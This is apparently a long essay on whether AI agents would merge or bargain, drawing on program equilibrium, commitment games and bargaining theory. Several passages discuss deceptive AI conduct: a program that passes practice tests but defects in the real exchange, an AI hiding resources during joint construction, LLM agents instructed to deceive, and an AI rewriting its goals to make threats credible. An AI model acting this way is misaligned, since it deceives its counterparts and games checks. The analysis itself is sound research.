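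He found evidence against several innocent explanations for the gap. Worse land was an unlikely cause, because the women's plots were similar to the men's in soil and position, and they were smaller, which usually went with higher yields. Distance alone could not explain the gap, which remained among plots within 100 metres of the house. He also found no significant difference between the farming methods available to men and to women.

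Udry suggested that wives avoided lending their husbands land in exchange for a share of the crop because they might never get it back. In these villages, someone who borrows a plot year after year gradually acquires a claim to it. Hiring a husband to work on his wife's land was not a realistic option either. If Udry is right, households lost about 6% of these crops because their members could not rely on one another's promises.

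*Gender, social norms, and household production in Burkina Faso* finds that the household head's plots receive more labour and produce higher yields. Udry also found that heads got higher yields than other men in the same household, so gender can't fully explain the differences in yield. Nuclear families in rural Burkina Faso come close to using their resources efficiently, while extended families do not, perhaps because close relatives care more about one another. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still consider it unresolved whether measurable or unmeasured differences cause the productivity gap between men and women.

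Cooperation within a household nevertheless seems to help. Udry estimated that villages could have produced 13% more crops by moving labour and fertilizer between households, more than twice what they lost by allocating them poorly within households. Husbands and wives who kept separate plots still shared resources better than neighbours did.

### What better promises would change

Those who expect AIs to merge can reply that none of these people could easily make reliable promises. A husband can't show his wife a proof that he will return her field, and few couples can bind themselves for life. The evidence may therefore show only what happens when commitment is weak.

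Hart supports this reply when he concedes that a procedure based on work by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole could protect the power plant and the mine without either buying the other. Suppose both know what it costs to dig clean coal, but a court does not. The mine's manager says it costs 50 a tonne, and the plant's owner challenges him, claiming it costs 30. The manager must then pay a large fine to a third party, and he is offered 40 a tonne for the coal. If his true cost is 30, he will accept, which exposes the lie, and the owner will receive the fine. If it is 50, he will refuse, and she must pay a fine too. The manager therefore has no reason to lie, and the owner has no reason to challenge him when he tells the truth.

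Hart knew of no contract that used such a procedure, and he concluded that people are not fully rational. Fully rational agents might use it, and they would then have less need to merge or to rely on ownership for protection from hold-up. In the power plant example, a contract covering both projects brings in 45, while a merger brings in 20.

The same is true of the farms. If a wife could lend out her field with an unbreakable right to get it back, the household could recover much of the lost 6%, and she would still own the field. Better promises would remove many of the disadvantages of staying separate as well as many of the obstacles to merging. If the members also used such promises to give up their right to leave, their weights would stop moving, and the group could act on one set of weights while its members kept their property.

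Alice can be mistaken about her own goals even if she can make better promises. She can check that every line of the successor's code does exactly what she asked for and still have asked for the wrong thing, a mistake that is harder to undo the more firmly she has bound herself.

Alice could insist on a clause that lets her withdraw her resources if she discovers she was wrong about her goals. But Bob can't easily tell a real discovery from an excuse. If a rival offered Alice better terms, she could claim such a discovery and ask for a larger share to stay. The clause would protect her, but it would also let the weights on their goals shift again, which the merger was supposed to stop.

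## Whether agents can prove their commitments to each other

A conditional promise works only if the other side can find out what the promiser has committed to do. The divorcing couple could rely on flexible lawyers because everyone knew each lawyer's type. Computer programs might get the same assurance by reading each other's code before they act. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither program's owner could gain by submitting a different one.

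### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Rose and Bill, who still want each other's caps, each give a program to a referee. The referee shows both texts to both programs, runs them, and moves the caps as they direct. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit the same program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    give
otherwise:
    keep
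```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and note that two earlier writers had described it. When two copies meet, the texts match, so both give, and Rose and Bill get 2 each. If Rose changes anything in her program, the texts differ and Bill's program keeps his cap. She then gets 1 if her program keeps her cap and 0 if it gives it away, so she can't gain by switching. The same is true for Bill.

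CliqueBot is simple because it only compares two files, without predicting what the other program will do. But this also makes it brittle. If Bill's copy contains one extra space, both programs keep their caps, even though both owners meant to cooperate. Rose could list other texts for her program to accept, but she would have to do so in advance.

She could instead have her program run Bill's to see what it does. But if Bill's program also starts by running hers, neither will ever finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) avoids this with a program that gives unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. If both players use this program, each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program gives, and every program above it copies that. If her program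 always kept her cap instead, she would get Bill's only 5% of the time and average 1.1 instead of 2.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also look for a proof of what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works like this:

```
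DupocBot(k), given the other program's code:
    search all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that
        the other program cooperates with DupocBot(k)
    if the search succeeds: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The wording of the other program doesn't matter. Barasz and colleagues showed that two copies of FairBot, a similar program with no limit on the length of proofs, cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

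The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets itself. To cooperate, Rose's copy needs a proof that Bill's cooperates, and Bill's needs a proof that Rose's does. Each proof would seem to have to contain the other, in an endless regress. If so, both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The two programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because their code shows that a proof of it would make both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

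His argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose *S* has a proof. Combining *S* with the fact that it has a proof gives us a proof that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This shows that if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what *S* states. We have therefore proved *S*, so both programs cooperate. The argument is finite and never traces an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other. The version with a limit on the length of proofs needs more care but reaches the same result.

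CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more trusting than DupocBot. The reasoning is the same as for two DupocBots, with the actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same exchange turns any proof about their behaviour into another proof of equal length. The two must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

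FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues considered a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against a program that always cooperates. If Rose had promised to give her cap to anyone who asked, PrudentBot would take it without giving anything in return.

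Proof-based programs have two practical weaknesses. Searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too much computing, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. The programs can also fail to recognize a partner that would cooperate. Suppose Bill's program cooperates only after its search for some other fact has failed. Rose's DupocBot must then prove that that search fails, and this proof may be longer than any her program examines. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question about the length of proofs in arithmetic.

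### What commitments can hold in place

Commitment devices can sustain many outcomes besides a fair exchange of caps. Tennenholtz proved an earlier version of the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, for programs that read each other's code. That version has the same minimum payoff for each player, but it covers only payoffs that the two could reach by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomizing. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

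To see why this is true, take any such outcome and write it into CliqueBot. If the texts match, the program plays its owner's part in the outcome. If they don't, it does whatever hurts the other player most, which in the caps example means keeping the cap. Rose can secure only 1 against an opponent who always keeps, so she will stay with any arrangement that gives her more than that. The following arrangements are all stable:

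| If the texts match | Worth to Rose | Worth to Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Both always give | 2 | 2 |
| Rose always gives, Bill gives 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Each gives 10% of the time | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The second arrangement is lopsided, and the third leaves both players worse off than a simple exchange would. But if Rose alone submits a better program, the texts no longer match and she gets at most 1. The players could also submit programs that always keep, and neither could gain by changing theirs.

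Kalai and colleagues extended the result to actions that the players coordinate, for instance by tossing a coin that both can see. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* draws the same distinction between the two theorems. Coordination matters for indivisible prizes such as the hat that Alice and Bob both wanted. Suppose either can take the hat if the other stands aside, but they tear it if both grab it. If each independently grabs it half the time, each gets it only a quarter of the time. With a shared coin, each gets it half the time. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* proves that programs that work by simulation cannot sustain everything in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

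In Kalai and colleagues' model, commitments are voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without one, but the other player's commitment may punish them for doing so. Each player must therefore receive at least what they could secure under attack, which can be less than they would get if the talks failed (the disagreement point). If Alice would get 0.5 without a deal but only 0.2 if Bob attacked her, a pair of commitments could hold her at 0.3. Commitments can sustain nearly every outcome better than the disagreement point, and some that are worse, but they don't determine which one the players will choose.

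### How much each side has to see

Giving can be better for Rose even if Bill's program sometimes mispredicts hers. Say his program predicts correctly, with probability *q*, whether hers will give or keep, and gives if it predicts that hers will give but otherwise keeps. If her program gives, she gets his cap with probability *q*, for an average of 2*q*. If it keeps, his program gives by mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and her average is 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. Giving has the higher average when *q* is above 75%.

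A merger may require more confidence. If misreading a successor's code would be as bad for Alice as misdescribing her own goal, she would need to be at least 91.5% sure she had read the code correctly.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, played a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid each side 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one side defected, it got 3 and the other got −1. Instead of the other program's code, each program received a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if enough of the probability fell on programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them, and the researchers called the required share its caution. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the signal revealed nothing about the other program, to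 1, where it identified the program exactly.

Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, when the signals reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In simulated populations where programs that earned more became more common, every population ended in full cooperation at transparencies of 0.48 and above. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on how similar the code looked. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

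These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unproven assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The programs also had an easier task than agents dividing steel, because they could only cooperate or defect and didn't have to choose among cooperative outcomes that favoured different sides.

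Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some kinds of information are useless. Suppose Rose can always replace her program with one that looks the same to Bill but acts differently, and Bill can do the same to her. Pure program equilibria can then sustain only outcomes that would be stable without commitments. For example, if Bill tests her program on ten practice exchanges, she can submit one that hands over her cap in all ten and keeps it in the real one. The tests help him only if her program can't distinguish them from the real exchange.

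### Programs written by language models

Until recently, researchers studied these games mainly with programs that people had written to illustrate a point. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write the programs instead. They first showed various models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. The models were less accurate on strategies that used chance.

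If that accuracy carried over, it would be enough for the exchange of caps but not for Alice's merger. The task was also easier than DupocBot's, because the opponent's behaviour was fixed and did not depend on anyone's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximize their own score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten contests of ten rounds. In every round after the first, each agent could read the other's previous program before writing a new one, and the new programs could read each other as they ran. The programs played either ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point and the other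 loses two.

The agents with deceptive instructions did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the others. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate a long competition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their score displaced both.

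These contests are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they first appear. The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, much like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Since each game lasted ten moves, a player could punish a defection without reading any code. Rose and Bill exchange caps only once, so neither can punish a defection on a later move.

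### Building the successor together

A referee guarantees that the programs Rose and Bill submit are the ones that run. Two AIs dealing directly with each other have no such guarantee, since either could publish CliqueBot and run something else.

Freeman's joint construction is meant to solve this problem. As Dai set it out, the two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on an algorithm for making decisions. They build a new machine together, and each monitors the work to make sure it runs the agreed algorithm. Each then transfers its resources to the machine and shuts down. Neither needs to know what code the other was running, because that code no longer controls anything.

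When a reader asked for a version simple enough to program, Dai described a construction service. Each player submits the text of a program, and the service builds one machine for each different text. The players may transfer their resources to the machines, which then act for them. In equilibrium, everyone submits the same program and transfers everything. The program cooperates if everyone has done both and defects otherwise. If Rose submits a different text or keeps her cap, the machine that has Bill's cap keeps it, and she gets at most 1.

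This service relies on matching texts, as CliqueBot does, but a stray space is less likely to cause a mismatch because the parties agree on the exact wording beforehand. Dai wanted to replace the courts that enforce agreements. He treated bargaining as a separate problem and left open how the parties would agree on a text.

Joint construction makes contracts more reliable as well as mergers, so it favours merger less than it might seem to. Two AIs could take turns being rebuilt under each other's supervision and remain separate, each with its own resources and with conditional promises in its new code. One critic described joint construction as merely another way to enforce promises about code, and questioned whether the two AIs had ever been separate processes. Joint construction also verifies only the new machine, so an AI that has hidden resources elsewhere could still cheat.

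### Goals that nobody can read

Joint construction helps little if, as Ngo objected, nobody can find an AI's goals among the millions or billions of numbers that make up a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle for agents that try to adapt to each other. Feeding one network's numbers into another takes too much computing, and the numbers are a poor guide to behaviour, partly because different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write strategies as ordinary code, which other models can interpret, though this does not make the network that wrote the code readable.

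Ngo also thought that an AI might change its goals to bargain better. Suppose Alice tells Bob that getting less than 70% of a cake would make her so angry that she would rather destroy it. This is a lie, and Bob doesn't believe her. She could then use joint construction, a method intended to prevent deception, to replace herself with an agent that really would destroy the cake. Bob can verify the new agent's code, so the threat is now credible, and he prefers 30% of the cake to none.

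Dai replied that the parties would have to negotiate over each other's real goals, using evidence such as records of how each AI was trained. He expected a superintelligent AI to have a good idea of another's goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an AI that is better at detecting deception will probably face others that are better at deceiving. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable might not reveal its current goals either, since a sincere change of goals can look much like more skilful deception.

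Another participant suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internals in a way that others could check, but only to an AI that offered to do the same. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately leaving some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, the spies could report that no attack was under way.

Agents can achieve more if they can reveal information on agreed conditions than if they can only reveal it unconditionally. In the earlier example, the steelmaker would accept as little as 40 a tonne and the carmaker would pay up to 60. If the steelmaker reveals its limit first, the carmaker can offer 41. If each instead commits to reveal its limit only if the other does the same and agrees to split the difference, the price is 50. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which agents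 can reach an efficient outcome with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

But this doesn't provide a way to read a neural network. The steelmaker may be able to prove its costs with invoices, but an AI would have to show that what it disclosed actually determined its behaviour. If it could disclose the same thing and still act differently, the other side would learn no more than Bill did from his practice exchanges.

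Ngo's objection is more serious for mergers than for contracts. Alice and Bob could divide their steel by putting a short, readable program in charge of the warehouse lock, even if neither could read the other's mind. But a successor meant to replace them both would need to contain both of their goals.

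## Whether the power to commit produces agreement or deadlock

Suppose Alice and Bob can make any promise binding and prove to each other that they have done so. They still have to agree on what to promise. Optimists expect rational agents to reach an agreement, because a fight destroys things that both sides want.

### Why fighting looks irrational

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the argument with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Splits that both prefer to war also exist when one side is much stronger. If it had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth $70 to it and −$10 to its opponent, so both would be better off if the stronger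 side took $80 and the weaker side $20.

An indivisible prize need not prevent agreement, because the parties can draw lots for it. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts this way. But as with Dai's coin toss, the loser may renege. If a state with a 90% chance of winning a war agrees to roll a ten-sided die instead and loses, it can attack anyway. The weaker side then has to win both the roll and the war, so its chance falls from 10% to 1%. Agents who can bind themselves don't have this problem, so one of the two explanations for war between rational states that Fearon finds most convincing doesn't apply to them. The other is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to lie about them.

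A participant in the forum debate about merger expected AIs to overcome this second obstacle too, because they would eventually agree on every question of fact, including who would win a war. They could then skip the war and divide their resources according to its predicted result, with more to share because they hadn't fought.

Fearon's argument proves that a deal better than war exists. But there are usually many such deals, and the power to commit gives each side a way to hold out for the one it likes best.

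### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on conflict between AIs, describes how commitment can go wrong even when neither side lies, breaks a promise or misjudges the other's strength. Two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has built. Each locks in its demand, expecting the other to settle for 40%, and they discover only after both are bound that their demands add up to 120%.

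An escape clause may not solve the problem. Alice could demand 60% unless Bob has already made an incompatible demand. But if Bob expects her to back down, he has an incentive to make one, so she may prefer a commitment with no escape clause.

The economist Thomas Schelling described how a bargainer can gain by making his own options worse, and the danger of doing so. In Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, a man wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he won't pay more is unconvincing, because he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

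Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the parties know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if they bargain by post, and an offer binds its author on signing, the buyer may commit to $16,000 while the seller's letter committing to $19,000 is on its way, and then there is no sale. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because nothing the other side writes can deter him from committing.

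Real commitments are rarely absolute. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who could each withdraw a demand at a loss whose size only that bargainer knew. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarizes his finding that disagreement can occur, and that when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. A bargainer who will probably lose little by backing down has little to fear from making a bold demand, but occasionally both sides find that they would lose too much by backing down.

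### When better commitments make things worse

In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen study commitments that wear off at random. In their 2008 model, commitments were permanent, but an attempt to commit could fail. In a simple version of that model, Alice and Bob divide a prize worth 1. Each can try, at negligible cost, to commit to taking all of it. If only one succeeds, that person gets everything. If both succeed, nobody gets anything, and if neither does, they split the prize equally.

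Let *q* be the chance that an attempt works. If Bob doesn't try, Alice can expect ½ by not trying either and *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 by trying, which is more. If Bob does try, she can expect (1 − *q*)/2 by holding back and (1 − *q*²)/2 by trying, which is again more as long as *q* is below 1. Both therefore try:

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of deadlock | Each expects | Each would expect by holding back alone |
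|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

If neither could commit, each would get 0.5. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it gets worse as their commitments become more reliable.

If attempts to commit never fail, the model has three possible outcomes. In two of them, either Alice or Bob commits and takes everything, because the other gains nothing by committing against someone who is certain to have done so. In the third, both are likely to try. For example, if trying lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, each tries 98% of the time, and they deadlock about 96% of the time.

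Commitments that wear off are less destructive. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's later model, both bargainers begin with incompatible demands and agree only when one commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. This counts against the case for merger, which relies on promises that never decay, but doesn't refute it. Alice and Bob could avoid the deadlock if each could make a commitment conditional on the other's, as the divorcing couple did by hiring flexible lawyers. They would still need to choose compatible conditions.

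### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Kokotajlo thinks such agents will bully anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already committed, so each wants to commit first.

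Bob can in effect commit first even if he acts after Alice, because if she can predict his choice before making her own, his choice constrains hers. Learning about Bob can therefore weaken her position, much as receiving a letter could weaken Schelling's bargainer. Both would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while still ignorant.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this collision, because agents may have to choose their commitments before they are intelligent enough to foresee it. He also expects AIs to be able to commit more easily than people, since an AI may only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it.

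Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is serious. The pressure to commit first depends on whether the other side can see or predict a commitment in time to give way to it. If Bob will learn nothing about Alice until he has made his own choice, she gains nothing by hurrying. The race is most dangerous when agents can predict one another well enough to hope the other will give way, but not well enough to avoid making incompatible commitments.

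### Promises to pay

Agents who can make binding promises to pay each other for cooperating can still end up with an inefficient outcome. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that this can happen even when the players know everything about each other and contracts cost nothing. In their model, the players simultaneously announce binding payments that depend on what each of them does, and then play the game.

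Consider Rose and Bill's caps again, with values in money. Suppose the caps look good together, so that owning both is worth 3.5 instead of 3. Exchanging caps still creates the most value, 4 in total. But Rose could keep her own cap and promise Bill slightly more than 1 for his. He would accept, because keeping his cap would be worth only 1. Rose would end up with almost 2.5 and Bill with just over 1, which is 0.5 less in total than if they had exchanged caps.

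Bill could make Rose the same offer. Whatever payments they attach to an exchange, they have only 4 to share, so at least one of them gets no more than 2. That person would do better by announcing an offer to buy. If the other's promised payments interfered with this offer, the buyer could cancel them by promising to pay back the same amounts. So no pair of announced payments can make the exchange stable.

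Jackson and Wilkie's promises depend on what the other player does, not on what the other player has promised. The conditional commitments that Kalai and colleagues studied can make the exchange stable.

### The price of secrets

So far, each party has known what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that a seller owns a machine worth *c* to her and *v* to a buyer, and each knows only their own figure. The two figures are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade creates a gain of *v* − *c*, so they should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

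In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee this without outside money. Their theorem covers any case in which the two sides draw their values independently from continuous ranges that overlap. It says that a procedure can't have all four of these properties:

- Each party does best by reporting its value truthfully, if the other does.
- Each party, knowing its own value, is willing to take part.
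- Nobody outside has to contribute money.
- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

If the price depended on the value the buyer reported, he would understate it. He has no reason to do so if he pays the seller's value, *c*, and he then wants to trade exactly when his own value, *v*, is higher. But this gives him the entire gain from the trade, *v* − *c*. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive *v*, which gives her the entire gain too. The trade produces that gain only once, so an outsider must supply the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme of payments avoids a shortfall.

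In this example, the gap *d* between the two values has a density of 1 − *d*. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure that needs no outside money allows a trade only when the gap is at least ¼, so its average gain is the integral from ¼ to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of what was possible.

A sealed-bid sale can achieve this. Each party writes down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the machine at *v* bids ⅔*v* + 1/12, and a seller who values it at *c* asks for ⅔*c* + ¼. If it is worth 0.6 to him and 0.4 to her, he bids 0.48 and she asks for 0.52, so they don't trade and they miss a gain of 0.2.

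The theorem does not apply if the parties commit before they learn their own values. They could agree that the buyer will get the machine whenever he reports the higher value, and that he will pay ¼ + (*v*² − *c*²)/2 whether or not he gets it. Each then does best by reporting truthfully if the other does, and together they gain the full 1/6. When they sign, each can expect to gain 1/12. But a buyer who later finds that the machine is worthless to him can expect to lose 1/12, and would leave if he could. Early commitment causes the deadlock over 60%, but here it makes full cooperation possible. Agents who already know their own goals and strengths when they meet are too late to sign such a contract.

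### Lying about goals

An agent can also lie about what it wants from a division. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed to divide a cake by Nash's rule, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If both are honest, they get half each. But Alice could claim that she values only what she gets beyond half the cake. If her share is *x*, the rule now maximizes (*x* − ½)(1 − *x*), which gives her three quarters.

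If Bob makes the same claim, no cut of the cake seems to benefit both of them, so a rule that considers only definite cuts would produce no agreement. Their lies leave them in the same position as the two AIs that each demanded 60%. If Alice expects Bob to lie, she does better by telling the truth and taking a quarter.

Verifying goals might expose the lie, but, as Ngo pointed out, Alice could then make it true by changing her goals. A referee could remove the incentive to do either by working out how each party would want to misrepresent or change its goals, and then acting as if the party had done so. The parties could then safely be honest, but the outcome would be no better than if they had lied or changed their goals. If both would have exaggerated until no agreement was possible, the result would still be deadlock.

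### Three parties and a majority

A third party can also prevent a lasting agreement, even when no one has secrets. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing 100, and any two of them can impose a division. Alice and Bob might agree on 50 each. Carol, who would get nothing, can offer Bob 60 and keep 40. Alice can then offer Carol 50, and so on without end.

In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting alone, and here it is empty. Any pair with less than 100 between them could take the 100 and do better, so a division in the core must give every pair at least 100. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each person twice, so the three shares would have to come to at least 150, but there is only 100 to divide.

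A contract signed by all three ends the cycle, because it forbids Bob to accept Carol's offer. But if Alice and Bob can bind themselves to each other first, they have no reason to include Carol. A unanimous contract works if no pair can get anything without the third person's consent, or if all three sign before anyone knows which pair will form. In the second case, suppose that each pair is equally likely to form and that forming one wastes 10 of the 100. Without a unanimous contract, each person can expect 30, so all three should prefer one that gives each of them a third of the 100.

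Requiring unanimous consent puts every possible division in the core, so the core no longer helps predict which one they will choose. It also gives each person a veto, which they can use to hold out. Under majority rule, if Carol commits to demanding 60, Alice and Bob can leave her out. If they need her signature, they must give in or get nothing, and each of them can make the same demand.

Powerful AIs that can merge may first form a coalition against someone else. If any two of three AIs could defeat the third, each has a reason to join a pair quickly, before the other two pair up.

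### Sharing secrets on conditions

Agents can avoid some of these failures by revealing their secrets. The theorem about the buyer and seller assumes that they can say whatever they like about their values. If they could prove those values, they could trade at the midpoint. With a conditional agreement to disclose, like the one between the steelmaker and the carmaker, the buyer and seller would trade at 0.5 instead of missing the sale.

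Conditional disclosure can also help when a secret loses its value once the other side knows it. Suppose Alice has a weapon that would work only if Bob didn't expect it. She can't prove that she deserves a larger share without showing him the weapon, but Bob could commit in advance to give her a larger share if an agreed procedure confirms that she has it. But even mentioning a secret weapon might help him prepare for it, so the parties would do best to agree on such a procedure before either has anything to hide.

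Disclosure does not prevent two AIs from each demanding 60%. They could know everything about each other's strengths and goals and still commit to incompatible demands.

### Making failure cheaper

A different approach leaves the parties' demands unchanged but reduces the harm when they conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed it into a formal theory, published in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two states that would have gone to war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have.

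*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In its main example, two people (here Alice and Bob) have AI assistants arrange a meeting at one of three times (here morning, afternoon and evening). A morning meeting is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, an afternoon meeting is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and an evening meeting is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

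Suppose that Alice's program always insists on the morning, because she thinks Bob's will probably give way, and Bob's always insists on the afternoon for the same reason. They never meet. Each could instead wrap the original program in another that renegotiates:

```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two original programs would do together
    if the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement:
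        carry out the improvement
    otherwise: act as the original program would
otherwise:
    run the original program
```

If both propose the evening as the improvement, they meet then and each get 1. Alice hasn't softened her demand, so if Bob's original program would have given way, she still gets her morning meeting and her 3. Being willing to renegotiate therefore can't leave her worse off, as long as Bob doesn't treat her worse because of it.

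The parties might disagree about which improvement to make, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's proposals. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, neither side loses by proposing enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. For Alice that payoff is 1, which is what she would get by accepting Bob's afternoon. If the guarantee gives Bob no more than he would get by surrendering completely, it gives him no reason to bargain harder.

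How much the guarantee helps depends on the problem. In the meeting example, it saves 2 of the 4 units of payoff that a morning or afternoon meeting would produce. But if Alice and Bob are dividing steel, one Pareto-optimal outcome gives it all to Bob and another gives it all to Alice, so each is guaranteed only the payoff of having no steel. That would protect them from a war that left them worse off than having no steel, but not from a deadlock in which the steel is wasted. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can fail to do better than the guaranteed minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

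The theorem assumes that the players can read each other's programs exactly, choose their programs independently, and don't expect anyone to punish them for offering to renegotiate. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni questions some of these assumptions. For example, Bob might respond only to the fact that Alice renegotiates, and bargain harder against everyone who does. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the 2025 algorithm needs revision, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

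Making failure less harmful can also encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. DiGiovanni considers an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side renegotiates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would not. Renegotiation can only help once the agent has made its demand, but the prospect of renegotiation has already made a clash more likely.

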